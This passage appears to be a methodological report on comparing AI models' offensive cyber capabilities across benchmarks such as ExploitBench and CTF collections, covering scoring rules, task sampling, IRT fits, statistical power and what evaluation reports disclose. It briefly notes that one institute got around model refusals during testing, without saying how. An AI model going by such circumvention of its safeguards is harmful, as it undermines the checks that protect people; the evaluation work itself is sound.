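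Budgets in different units are harder to compare. Lee and Brumley cap turns because a time limit penalises models on slow servers and a cost limit penalises expensive ones. The model card *GLM-5.3*, which Z.ai published with that model, gives an example from ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit development. With two hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36. With six hours, the counts were 130 and 70. Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 generates 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3 generates 40, so GLM-5.3 could generate about as many tokens in two hours as Kimi K3 could in six. Comparing those two runs, GLM-5.3 solved 1.5 times as many tasks as Kimi K3 (105 to 70), whereas it solved almost three times as many when both had two hours.

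### Numbers of runs, agent software and safeguards

Unequal numbers of attempts bias best-of scores, but an evaluator can correct for this. If one model had n attempts at a task and succeeded c times, while the other had only k attempts, the fair best-of-k score for the first model is the chance that k of its attempts, picked at random, include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that succeeded once in five attempts gets 0.6 for best-of-three, instead of the 1 it would get for best-of-five.

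The choice between average and best-of scoring can reverse a ranking even when each model gets the same number of runs. In A Security's test of web vulnerabilities, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks above GLM-5.3 on average score because it found more flaws per run. But GLM-5.3 ranks higher on best-of score because, Infosecurity Magazine reports, it was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs.

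Agent software can reverse a ranking too. Lee and Brumley ran nine models with and without coaching messages. Without coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro captured at least one flag inside V8's sandbox on 16 of the 41 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 on 13. With coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 8 and GPT-5.5 rose to 22. In OpenAI's agent program, Codex, GPT-5.5 reached 20 at about a fifth of the cost per attempt.

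Their results give a rough estimate of the error from comparing a coached model with an uncoached one. Across the nine models, the effect of coaching has a standard deviation of 4.4 vulnerabilities, or 11 points. This figure is crude because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for nearly all of the variation, but it is larger than the chance error of about 7 points in GPT-5.5's uncoached result. Running one model under both conditions and applying its change to the others would not correct the error, because the effect differs so much between models.

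Two tests of the same model can give very different results. Mythos Preview's results in Lee and Brumley's study amount to arbitrary code execution in about 29% of all attempts, compared with 14% in Anthropic's test on the same benchmark. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's test, only six fewer than Mythos Preview. If Anthropic ran both models the same way, that comparison is sound and shows a near tie. Comparing GLM-5.3's 12% with the 29% from Lee and Brumley would instead suggest that Mythos Preview was more than twice as good.

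Hosting and prompts also affect results. CAISI warns that GLM-5.2 may give different results when tested through Z.ai's service than on CAISI's own servers. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Such a check can reveal a faulty installation, but neither benchmark tested cyber skills, so it does not rule out problems specific to long agent runs.

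Safeguards affect a comparison most when only one model has external filters. No model had them in CAISI's capability tests, so its comparison is a reasonably fair measure of capability. Vals used a restricted-access version of OpenAI's model, so its results compare what an approved OpenAI partner could do to what anyone could do with DeepSeek. Ordinary OpenAI customers might be able to do much less.

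### Two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 8 report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 ± 0.9% on ExploitBench. Fifteen days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported a score of 24% for the same model on the same 41 vulnerabilities. Neither document explains the difference.

If the published 0.9 is a fair guide to the variation between attempts, the difference between the scores is about twice its standard error, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation.

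A change in the scoring rule seems more likely. The ± 0.9 in CAISI's first report is consistent with averaging three attempts, and the public ExploitBench leaderboard also averages over runs, according to Epoch AI. But the model card *GLM-5.3* counts a flag if any of three runs captured it, at least for GLM-5.3's own score. It lists GLM-5.2 at 24.4% and Kimi K3 at 32.2%, which match the rounded scores in the joint assessment. Z.ai may have copied these numbers from the institutes, so the match does not confirm which rule the institutes used.

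The size of the gap fits this explanation. A score of 21.4% is 3.4 flags per vulnerability, and 24.4% is 3.9. If GLM-5.2 always captured the two flags for running the patched code, it captured 1.4 further flags in an average attempt and 1.9 in at least one of three attempts. It would then have captured each further flag within its ability in about 75% of attempts. Lee and Brumley found similar consistency for the flags inside the sandbox. On vulnerabilities where a model reached that tier at all, 60 to 80% of its attempts did so. But a change in the agent software or the hosting could also have raised the score by 3 points, and only the institutes can say what caused the gap.

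Until they do, readers should compare Kimi K3 only with the GLM-5.2 score from the same assessment. With the decimals from the model card, Kimi K3's lead is 67 capability points. Using CAISI's earlier 21.4% instead would increase the lead to 97 points without any change in Kimi K3's performance.

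## Choosing the tasks when only some can be run

Hosting problems limited what UK AISI and CAISI could run on Kimi K3. When the limit is money or time, the evaluator usually knows it in advance and can choose which tasks to run. The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to claim, because a subset that estimates the full-run score well may be poor for ranking models, and vice versa. Evaluators have four main options: draw tasks at random, draw them at random within each area and difficulty level, run only tasks of medium difficulty, or choose each task based on the results so far.

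### Random draws

To draw tasks at random, the evaluator numbers them and has a computer pick some, recording the seed so that others can check the draw. A random draw requires no earlier results, gives an unbiased estimate of any model's full-run score, and makes the standard error formulas valid.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares scores on random subsets of a 519-question benchmark with scores on all the questions, using 287 past runs of a data-analysis agent. The average error was 2.94 percentage points with 100 questions, 1.79 with 200 and 1.18 with 300. Scaled from the 100-question error, the formula with the finite-population correction predicts errors of 1.81 and 1.23 points for the two larger subsets, so it works well here.

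An evaluator who chooses tasks at random draws only one subset, and it may give a misleading ranking. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, drew 100 random subsets of a web-navigation benchmark and compared each subset's ranking of AI agents with the full benchmark's. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical, ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

### Draws within areas and difficulty levels

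Stratified sampling reduces the role of luck. The earlier example stratified only by difficulty, but the evaluator can also stratify by area and difficulty together. Area matters because models do better in some areas than in others. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) finds that language models are strong on cryptography and forensics challenges but weaker on memory exploitation and obfuscated reverse engineering.

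Difficulty can matter even more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a score of 55% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 37 Cybench tasks, with the others excluded for infrastructure reasons. The model solved about 99% of the easy tasks, 50% of the 15 medium ones and 14% of the hard ones. If there were 11 easy and 11 hard tasks, which fits the overall score, then p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, averages 0.14 within difficulty levels, compared with 0.25 for the tasks as a whole. Drawing tasks at random from each level in proportion to its size, instead of from the whole set, would therefore reduce the variance of the estimated score by about 44%, as much as running three quarters more tasks.

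She and Lin used an extreme version. They estimated each question's difficulty from earlier runs, divided the questions by difficulty into one level for each question they could run, and chose the middle question from each level. The table gives the average error of their main methods in percentage points.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
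| One question from each difficulty level | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | Not stated |

Although adaptive testing was the most accurate, She and Lin deployed the fixed subsets because they were simpler to operate. The subsets also worked for five other families of agents without new difficulty estimates. But the middle question of a level isn't chosen at random, so the standard error formulas don't apply. She and Lin could measure the error directly only because they had hundreds of complete runs.

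An evaluator with no earlier results can still use task descriptions to choose which tasks to run. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 such strategies, including random draws, on ten agent benchmarks. The best strategy for estimating scores was to group tasks by features such as type, domain and length, and take one from each group in turn. With a fifth of the tasks, this had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. In one example, it estimated GPT 5.2 Codex's score on 500 coding tasks from 100 of them, with an error of 0.8 points, for $47 instead of $225. However, roughly one random draw in six would have come as close for an agent that fails about 27% of the tasks.

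Wrong difficulty labels make stratified sampling less efficient but don't bias the estimate, as long as the evaluator draws tasks randomly within each cell and weights the cells correctly. The estimate can be biased if the evaluator takes equal numbers of tasks from cells of different sizes without weighting the results, or takes no tasks from some cells. With two tasks per cell, the evaluator can barely estimate the spread of results within cells, so a few large cells are better than many small ones.

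### Tasks of middling difficulty

A task that every model solves, or that no model solves, doesn't help rank them. Ndzomga therefore proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved. Ndzomga's data cover eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The tasks were always chosen without using the results of the agents under test.

The rule removed 44 to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. On the eighth, SciCode, only four of 65 tasks were in the band, too few to use. With the number of tasks held equal, the average rank correlations with the full benchmark were:

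| Tasks chosen | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Middling difficulty | 0.91 |
| Easiest | 0.89 |
| Spread evenly over difficulty levels | 0.88 |
| Greedy search for the best predictors | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.82 |
| Hardest | 0.64 |

Choosing the easiest tasks worked well mainly because several of these benchmarks are so hard that even their easiest tasks are of medium difficulty. On Terminal-Bench, which had the most agents, random selections of tasks averaged 0.98, the same as the medium-difficulty tasks.

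Scores were much harder to predict than rankings. When Ndzomga predicted results for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best method for each benchmark still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But the predictions explained only 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90% when the other agents included some with the same scaffold. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

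Even the rankings deserve some caution. Some agreement is automatic because each subset is part of the benchmark it is supposed to predict, and the agents ranged from weak to strong, which makes them easier to rank. The 10% of pairs ranked in the wrong order are presumably mostly pairs of agents with similar scores, which are the pairs an evaluator most needs a test to separate.

None of the eight benchmarks covers cyber, but I see no reason the rule wouldn't work for ranking ordinary models on a large CTF collection.

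But cyber evaluators would first need full results from enough models. Ndzomga puts the minimum at five to ten agents and recommends closer to 15. CAISI's July table has four models with measured scores on both current benchmarks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) found that 12 models of varied capability, with up to 32 runs per task, were enough for stable difficulty estimates. At the prices Lee and Brumley paid, 32 runs of every ExploitBench task would cost about $268,000 for Mythos Preview alone.

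The rule also removes the tasks that matter most for safety. In Lee and Brumley's standard setup, none of the other eight models achieved arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities, but Mythos Preview achieved it on 18. Judging by those eight models, an evaluator who applied the rule before Mythos Preview would have dropped all 41. Ndzomga acknowledges that a large jump in capability can make the chosen tasks out of date and calls for a full run when one occurs, but an evaluator who runs only tasks with middling pass rates may not see how large the jump was.

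### Adaptive testing

In adaptive testing, the evaluator uses task difficulties from an earlier IRT fit and repeats four steps:

1. Start from a rough estimate of the model's level.
2. Run the task that would be most informative at that level, which in the one-parameter model is the one with a predicted success rate closest to 50%.
3. Re-estimate the level from all the results so far.
4. Stop when the budget runs out or the margin is small enough.

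The plain average of the results can't be used to compare models, because the procedure moves every model towards tasks it solves about half the time. The IRT level remains valid because the choice of tasks depends only on recorded results, and the evaluator can convert it to a full-run score by imputing results for the tasks that weren't run. With a good starting estimate of the level, the evaluator can run a few fewer tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts the level of a new pairing of model and scaffold from other agents' results, but this helps only if the model has already been tested on the benchmark with another scaffold.

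In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the method on eight safety benchmarks with results from up to 192 language models. The benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. For three of them, about ten adaptively chosen items gave 18 to 34% less error than ten random items, and cost 1 to 3% as much as the full benchmark.

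Most of that saving comes from accepting a larger error rather than from choosing better items. Error falls roughly with the square root of the number of items, so ten adaptive items were about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. The advantage also shrank as more items were used. With 50 items, random draws matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. She and Lin found the opposite, with one-ability adaptive testing doing better only when more items were used. Their difficulty estimates came from earlier versions of the same agent, which probably made the IRT predictions more reliable.

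Ten tasks would not be enough to estimate a model's cyber level. Under the one-parameter model, ten tasks with an even chance of success give a 95% margin of at least ±215 capability points, and 60 give at least ±88. Tasks that separate models more sharply would narrow the margin, but identifying them requires results from many models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a harm-refusal benchmark to half their models without stabilising assumptions, the 25 items that seemed to separate models most sharply kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. With suitable assumptions, the figure was 68%. Discrimination estimates from a cyber table with a dozen models would be far less dependable.

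Adaptive testing is also slow when tasks are long, because each task must finish before the evaluator can choose the next. The delay is minor for single-prompt tasks, but GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost two days. If a model's skills are uneven, a test that estimates a single ability may also draw most of its tasks from the area where task difficulty is closest to that estimate. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the number of tasks per area and adapting only within each area.

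### How many common tasks a comparison needs

The number of tasks needed depends on the smallest gap the evaluator wants to detect. A test has 80% power for a gap if it would find a statistically significant difference 80% of the time when the gap is real. The estimated gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and it will do so 80% of the time if the true gap Δ is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

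For two models with one attempt at each of the same n tasks, let d be the share of tasks that only one of them solves. The squared standard error of the lead is (d − Δ²)/n, so

n = 2.8² × (d − Δ²) / Δ².

With a 10-point gap and disagreement on a quarter of the tasks, this is 7.84 × 0.24/0.01, or about 190 common tasks. If the models took separate random draws of tasks, p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) would replace d − Δ², giving about 375 tasks per model for scores of 55% and 65%. The table covers other cases, with unpaired scores centred on 60%.

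| Gap to detect | Paired, 15% disagreement | Paired, 25% | Paired, 40% | Unpaired, per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 460 | 780 | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| 10 points | 110 | 190 | 310 | 375 |
| 20 points | Impossible | 41 | 71 | 90 |

One cell is impossible because two models that disagree on only 15% of tasks can't be 20 points apart. The evaluator can estimate d from pairs of models that have already been tested on the benchmark.

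The formula also gives the smallest gap that an existing test can reliably detect. When two models' results differ on 25% of tasks, that gap is about 8 percentage points for the 285 challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 for UK AISI's 70 narrow tasks and 20 for 41 tasks scored as pass or fail. These numbers apply to claims about similar tasks in general.

### Saturated tasks

The number of tasks is misleading if strong models solve nearly all of them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* calls a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer separate models of different capability. It counts a single task as saturated when the three strongest reference models all solve it.

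Suppose one model is 400 capability points ahead of another, which is a very large lead. On tasks that the weaker model solves 97% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 99.7% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 350 tasks per model to detect the difference with 80% power. On tasks whose difficulty is midway between the two models' capability levels, the weaker model succeeds 24% of the time and the stronger one 76%, so 11 tasks per model would be enough.

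The six longest tasks in UK AISI's narrow suite each take an expert at least eight hours. In 2026, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once UK AISI removed the token cap. The longest task takes 12 hours, so UK AISI can't use the suite to find the task length at which these models start to fail. Adding more short tasks would not help, and an evaluator who chose tasks by the pass rates of 2025 models would select many that the newest models always solve.

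A few saturated tasks are worth running, rather than counting them all as solved, because a model may fail an easy task unexpectedly. In a test of a similar shortcut, She and Lin reused the results of questions that the agent had consistently passed or failed. The error was 1.54 points when they ran 69% of the benchmark, compared with 0.93 for a random 67%.

Transcripts may contain some of the information that saturated scores lack. In the saturation study, a language model compared how pairs of models had solved the same tasks, and the researchers used its judgements to predict capability on harder tasks. The squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was at the average level of earlier models. Hiding the models' reasoning increased the error almost fourfold in the cyber domain, and companies often hide the reasoning of closed models. The method also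 underestimated the first reasoning models when the judge had information only about their predecessors, so it might miss the next big jump in capability too.

### When more tasks stop helping

Even with unsaturated tasks, a larger sample may not make a ranking more dependable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* adds the scaffold to the sources of error in the generalizability coefficient. V and R are again the variance of general capability and the remainder, T is the variance from models suiting some tasks better than others, and S is the same for scaffolds. With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

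V / (V + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s)).

As t grows, this approaches V/(V + S/s), and further tasks have less and less effect. On the nine benchmarks in the study, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. On the web-navigation benchmark, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. This limit applies to claims about the model itself. For rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was already between 0.94 and 0.99.

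Spreading the tasks across more benchmarks helped much more. With the same total number of tasks, projected reliability was 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for all nine. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach 0.71 for roughly $8,000, while the full set cost more than $47,000. These projections are for coding, web and office-type tasks, and they assume that the benchmarks are about equally informative. But cyber results also depend heavily on the area and on the scaffold, as the coaching messages in ExploitBench showed. An evaluator who has a few dozen tasks in one area should probably take the next ones from another area or repeat some with a second scaffold.

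### A design for 60 tasks in three areas

Suppose an evaluator can run a model on only 60 tasks across exploit development, web exploitation and reverse engineering. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average success rate over the three areas and compare it with models that have taken the whole suite. Assume that each area has three difficulty levels with the same number of tasks, and that the model will do about as well at each level as Claude 4.5 Sonnet did on Cybench.

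| Level | Expected success | Tasks per area | Tasks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 4 | 12 |
| Medium | 50% | 9 | 27 |
| Hard | 14% | 7 | 21 |

Error is smallest when the number of tasks at each level is proportional to the level's size times √(p(1 − p)), which gives about 2 easy, 11 medium and 7 hard tasks per area. The design uses two more easy tasks and two fewer medium ones, because two easy tasks would be too few to reveal a surprising weakness. If a model is likely to solve most medium tasks, the evaluator should replace more of them with hard tasks before testing starts.

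The procedure is as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the areas, the levels and their weights before running anything.
2. Within each area and level, put the tasks in random order and take them from the top. If several share a vulnerable program, keep one at random.
3. Run each task once, with the same scaffold, token budget and scoring rule as for the comparison models.
4. If an environment is broken, record the reason and take the next task on the list. Don't replace a task because the model failed or refused it.
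5. Average the results within each level, then average the three levels, then the three areas.
6. Compare the model with the others on these 60 tasks only, using the same weights.

If the assumptions hold, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points for the overall success rate, compared with ±13 for a simple random sample of 60 tasks. The margin for a single area is ±14. In a paired comparison, the design can reliably detect a gap of roughly 17 points, which is enough to distinguish GLM-5.2 from the leading models, but not two models ranked next to each other.

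Covering three areas also makes the estimate of general cyber capability more precise. Chance error on these 60 tasks is about 57 capability points. If models are as uneven across areas as CAISI's four were, the estimate's margin is ±124 points when the 60 tasks cover three areas, but ±147 when they all come from one.

The evaluator should not change the allocation once testing starts. Suppose that whenever the model solves the first four medium tasks in an area, they replace the remaining five with hard ones. A model that really solves 70% of medium tasks would then average 74% on them, because the evaluator stops only after a lucky streak. Any leftover money is better spent on a few runs of a cyber range, reported separately from the 60 tasks.

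## Testing whether the stated margin is wide enough and reporting it

The margins for the 60-task design and the interval around any partly tested model hold only if their assumptions do. An evaluator with full results for some other models can test such an interval by treating those models as if they had been only partly tested too.

### Hiding results and estimating them again

The check has five steps:

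1. Pick the models that took the whole suite.
2. For one of them, delete every result that the new model lacks. If the new model took only ExploitBench, keep only the ExploitBench results.
3. Refit the table, and calculate the model's level and 95% interval exactly as for the new model.
4. Record whether the interval contains the level estimated from the model's full results, and how far apart the two estimates are.
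5. Put the results back and repeat with the next model.

If the interval is wide enough, it should contain the full-coverage level about 95% of the time. The hidden results have to be the same ones the new model is missing. Hiding a random 80% of each model's results would leave some in every area, so the interval would probably look more reliable than it is.

Counting misses requires many models. With 20 models, correct intervals would miss once on average and four or more times in only 1.6% of cases. But if the intervals contained the full-coverage level only 80% of the time, there would still be fewer than four misses in about 41% of cases. The distances from step 4 contain more information than the count, so the evaluator should use both.

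The full-coverage level is also an estimate, and its error affects the count. It shares data with the partial estimate, so some of the chance error is the same in both. Suppose that the tasks are equally informative and chance is the only source of error. If the evaluator hides three quarters of the tasks, a correct 95% interval will contain the full-coverage level about 98% of the time, and if they hide half, 99%. A count of 95% would then mean that the interval is too narrow. With s as the standard error of the partial estimate and f as that of the full one, the fair margin for the distance between them is

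1.96 × √(s² − f²).

By contrast, a correct margin can look too narrow if the evaluator predicts the hidden benchmark's score and compares it with the measured score. The prediction error and the measurement error are independent, so the margin for this comparison should be 1.96 × √(s² + h²), where s is the standard error of the prediction and h is the standard error of the measured score. If h is as large as s, a correct 95% interval for the true score will contain the measured score only 83% of the time.

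### An example with CAISI's four models

The four models that CAISI scored on both of its current cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, a model's full-coverage level is the average of its levels on the two benchmarks. If GPT-5.5's CTF score were hidden, we would predict it from the model's ExploitBench level of −0.38 logits. The other three models did 0.55 logits better on the CTF benchmark than on ExploitBench, on average, so the predicted CTF level is −0.38 + 0.55 = 0.17 logits. The actual level is 0.87 logits, so the prediction is 122 capability points too low and the estimated full-coverage level is 61 points too low.

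The table repeats this for each model. The first margin uses CAISI's published ExploitBench errors, which appear to count every flag separately, and the second counts each vulnerability as one result.

| Model | Error in hidden CTF level | Error in overall level | Margin, flags separate | Margin, one result per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | −33 points | −17 points | ±18 points | ±130 points |
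| Mythos Preview | +85 | +43 | ±15 | ±107 |
| Opus 4.8 | +70 | +35 | ±16 | ±109 |
| GPT-5.5 | −122 | −61 | ±16 | ±108 |

The narrow margin contains the overall level for only one of the four models. A correct interval would do that badly about once in 2,000 tries, so four models are enough to reject the narrow margin. The wide margin contains all four levels, but this is much weaker evidence in its favour, because an interval that worked only 80% of the time would also contain all four 41% of the time. The wide margin also fails for GPT-5.5 if the aim is to predict the CTF level alone.

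### What to do when the interval fails

The pattern of the misses suggests the remedy. If most of them are in the same direction, the estimate is biased, and the evaluator should correct the estimate before widening anything. If the misses shrink as more tasks are run but stay too large for the margin, the method probably underestimates chance error, for instance by treating related flags as independent. The evaluator can then multiply the margin by

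k = √( average of (miss / standard error)² ).

If the misses stay about the same size however many tasks are run, the likely cause is uneven skill across areas. Multiplying the margin would then widen it too little for models with many results in one area. It is better to combine the margin with a fixed error by adding their squares and taking the square root, as in the earlier calculation for untested areas.

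For CAISI's four models and the narrow margin, k is about 5.3, which would widen a margin of ±16 points to just over ±80. Adding a fixed error instead gives nearly the same width. Neither figure accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only four models. Using the multiplier for four models (3.18 instead of 1.96) and allowing for uncertainty in the average difference widens the margin to ±129 points.

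With 19 fully tested models, a simpler method is to divide each model's miss by its margin and multiply the new model's margin by the largest of these ratios. If the new model is like the other 19, its own ratio is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the widened interval has a 95% chance of containing its full-coverage level. This works even if the misses aren't normally distributed, but the assumption that the new model resembles the old ones is questionable if they are nearly all closed American models and the new one is a Chinese open-weight model.

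Another way to recompute an interval is to resample the tasks and refit each time. *DualEval* (2026) did this 100 times for its rankings of language models, drawing questions separately within each benchmark. Models in the top three and bottom three places moved by at most one rank, while the 95% intervals for those in the middle spanned four to six ranks in three of its subject areas. The method accounts for error in the task difficulties, which the simple formula leaves out. But since every resample contains the same benchmarks, it can't show how a model would do on kinds of tasks that none of them cover.

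### Testing the method on simulated models

In a simulation, the evaluator sets the true levels, so there is no need to rely on a full-coverage estimate that has its own error. The evaluator generates results for invented AI models, removes some, estimates the levels from the rest and counts how often the interval contains the true level. The R package irtsim, listed on R-universe, does this for the one-parameter item response model with several patterns of missing results. It reports the bias and the share of intervals that contain the true value.

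A simulation can make a method look more accurate than it is if the simulated data follow the method's own assumptions. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* simulated eight security products facing six kinds of attack, with a third of the combinations missing. One poor product faced only easy attacks, and the best one faced mostly hard ones. Rankings by average score correlated 0.81 with the true ranking, and IRT rankings correlated 1.00. This is good evidence against averaging scores from different tests. But the simulation gave each product a single ability and 500 trials per kind of attack, so neither uneven skills nor chance could distort the IRT ranking much.

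The result changes if the invented models are uneven. Suppose they differ across areas as much as CAISI's four did, the evaluator tests only ExploitBench with a success rate of 32%, and the 95% interval covers only chance. It would contain the true value this often:

| What the level should represent | 41 tasks | 410 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit development in V8 | 95% | 95% |
| Average of ExploitBench and CTF levels | 91% | 65% |
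| Average over many areas | 87% | 51% |
| CTF level alone | 79% | 39% |

The interval does worse with 410 tasks because extra V8 tasks reduce only the chance error. A check that uses only V8 tasks would give 95% in both columns and so would not reveal the problem.

### How many models an IRT fit needs

The largest test of the estimation tools themselves comes from Jiang and colleagues, published in July 2026. They took task parameters and capability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, and used them to simulate tables of results under three common IRT models. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they compared four tools:

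- marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, which averages over the possible ability levels while estimating the tasks;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters;
- variational inference, a faster approximation to the same calculation;
- a neural network with paired branches for models and tasks.

The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle those benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and task parameters when there were few models or when the models' capabilities were not normally distributed. An evaluator with a small table might therefore do better with a slower tool. CAISI does not say which tool it uses.

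Jiang and colleagues also address the sample sizes and diagnostics needed for trustworthy use, but nobody outside CAISI can check the cyber chart against a minimum number of models. CAISI reports 35 models for its overall fit but gives no number for the separate cyber fit, and the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't give one either. Even 35 is small compared with the 192 language models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used for safety benchmarks. It would meet the working rule in *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent benchmark results, which fits the one-parameter model to a group of benchmarks only if at least 20 eligible models remain. But the distribution of models in *Messier* is skewed, with a long tail of weak ones, and CAISI's may be too, since its models range from the leading ones of several periods to ones well behind.

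The number of models that took both of two benchmarks can matter more than the total number of models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how well shared models link an old test to a new one. Links based on six or seven models could reliably detect a difference in scale between the tests only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models, if they were as noisy and as spread out as the ones observed. In CAISI's July table, only four models took both of its current cyber benchmarks. The full table behind the chart may have more links, through Cybench and CVE-Bench, but CAISI does not publish how many.

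The results can also show that the one-parameter model fits poorly. It assumes that a stronger model has a better chance on every task and that a harder task is harder for every model. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* calculates how often a table of results violates each assumption and accepts rates of up to 0.3. Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but trails it on the CTF benchmark, which is the kind of reversal to look for. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of shortened benchmarks, points out that the simulations by Jiang and colleagues don't settle how the tools behave when models have several separate abilities. This case matters most for a model tested in one area of cyber skill. If rankings change after small changes to the tasks or models, the survey recommends collecting more results, keeping the full benchmark or repairing it.

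### Scoring every missing task as failed, then as solved

Hiding other models' results tests only a known pattern of gaps. If nobody knows why results are missing, or if the reason may depend on what the results would have been, this test can't show how much the gaps distort the comparison. Costa gives an example that doesn't involve test scores. Whether a model's training compute is public is related to the developer's practice, whether the model is open and when it was released, so it would be wrong to assume the undisclosed figures are missing at random.

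The most cautious approach is to calculate the score twice, counting every missing task first as failed and then as solved. If a model solved S tasks and has no results for M of the N tasks in the suite, its full-run score must lie between S/N and (S + M)/N, as with refused runs. The width of this range is the share of tasks that are missing, so it is useful only when coverage is high. In the earlier hypothetical, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 19 of 60 CTF challenges and had no results on the other 225. Its range is 7% to 86%, which includes the scores of all four models with full results. If DeepSeek V4 Pro kept solving 32% of challenges, it would have to be run on about 125 of the 285 before the evaluator could be certain it would finish below GPT-5.5, and on about 256 for GLM-5.2.

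When both models have missing results, the worst case for the leader is that it would fail all its missing tasks and the other model would solve all of its own. If the leader is still ahead in that case, it is ahead on this benchmark regardless of why the results are missing. The range of possible margins doesn't account for chance error in generalizing to similar tasks outside the benchmark.

If the order does change, the evaluator can calculate how well the model would have to do on the missing tasks to change it. To equal GLM-5.2's 112 solved challenges, the hypothetical DeepSeek V4 Pro would have to solve 93 of the 225 missing ones, or 41%. It solved 32% of those it took, so it could easily reach 41% if the missing challenges were slightly easier. To equal GPT-5.5, it would have to solve 81% of them. The missing challenges would have to be much easier than the others for that to happen,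 and an evaluator who has the task list could check whether they are.

The same calculation works for a whole missing benchmark. Suppose that overall cyber capability is the plain average of the ExploitBench and CTF percentages. Kimi K3, with 32% on ExploitBench, could have an average anywhere between 16% and 66%, and its place among the other models would be open. The required CTF scores are more informative:

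| For Kimi K3's average to equal that of | It would need a CTF score of |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 31% |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% |
| Mythos Preview | 91% |

The last two scores are higher than any that CAISI measured, so Kimi K3 very probably trails those models under this definition. A CTF score of 54% is close to the 49% predicted earlier, so Kimi K3 may or may not match Opus 4.8. The GLM-5.2 row uses its ExploitBench score from the Kimi K3 assessment, while the other rows use scores from CAISI's earlier report. If the scoring rule changed between the two reports, as seems likely, the scores needed to match the three American models are, if anything, too low.

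### What a report should disclose

Readers can repeat these checks, or at least judge whether they are needed, if a report states:

- which tasks the evaluator ran and which it omitted, by kind and difficulty;
- why the omitted tasks are missing;
- the size of any subset and how the evaluator chose it;
- which scores are imputed, with a margin for each;
- what the interval includes, and its width in numbers;
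- for an IRT level, how many models and benchmarks the fit used and how it weighted them.

The table compares four publications from 2026 with this list.

| | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May | CAISI on GLM-5.2, July | UK AISI on open-weight models, July | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks run and omitted | Benchmarks named, CTF subset not described | Benchmarks named, CTF subset not described | 70 of 96, with a count for each level | 41 run for the level, omitted tests not listed |
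| Reason for gaps | None for the CTF subset | None | Comparison with older models | Hosting setup, no details |
| Size of subset | Not stated | Not stated | Stated | Stated |
| Imputed scores | Marked, no margin | Marked, no margin | None reported | None reported |
| What the interval includes | Not stated | Not stated | No margin in the text | Wider because of the single benchmark, otherwise not stated |
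| Models in the fit | 35 | 35 overall, cyber not stated | No IRT fit | Not stated |

UK AISI handles a reduced benchmark best. In footnotes, it explains the subset and reports a check against the full suite. In the main text, it discloses that some refusals occurred and explains how it got around them. The caption of its chart for The Last Ones gives the number of runs per model and the token limit. However, readers still can't tell from the text of the open-weight comparison how large a difference the 70 tasks could have missed.

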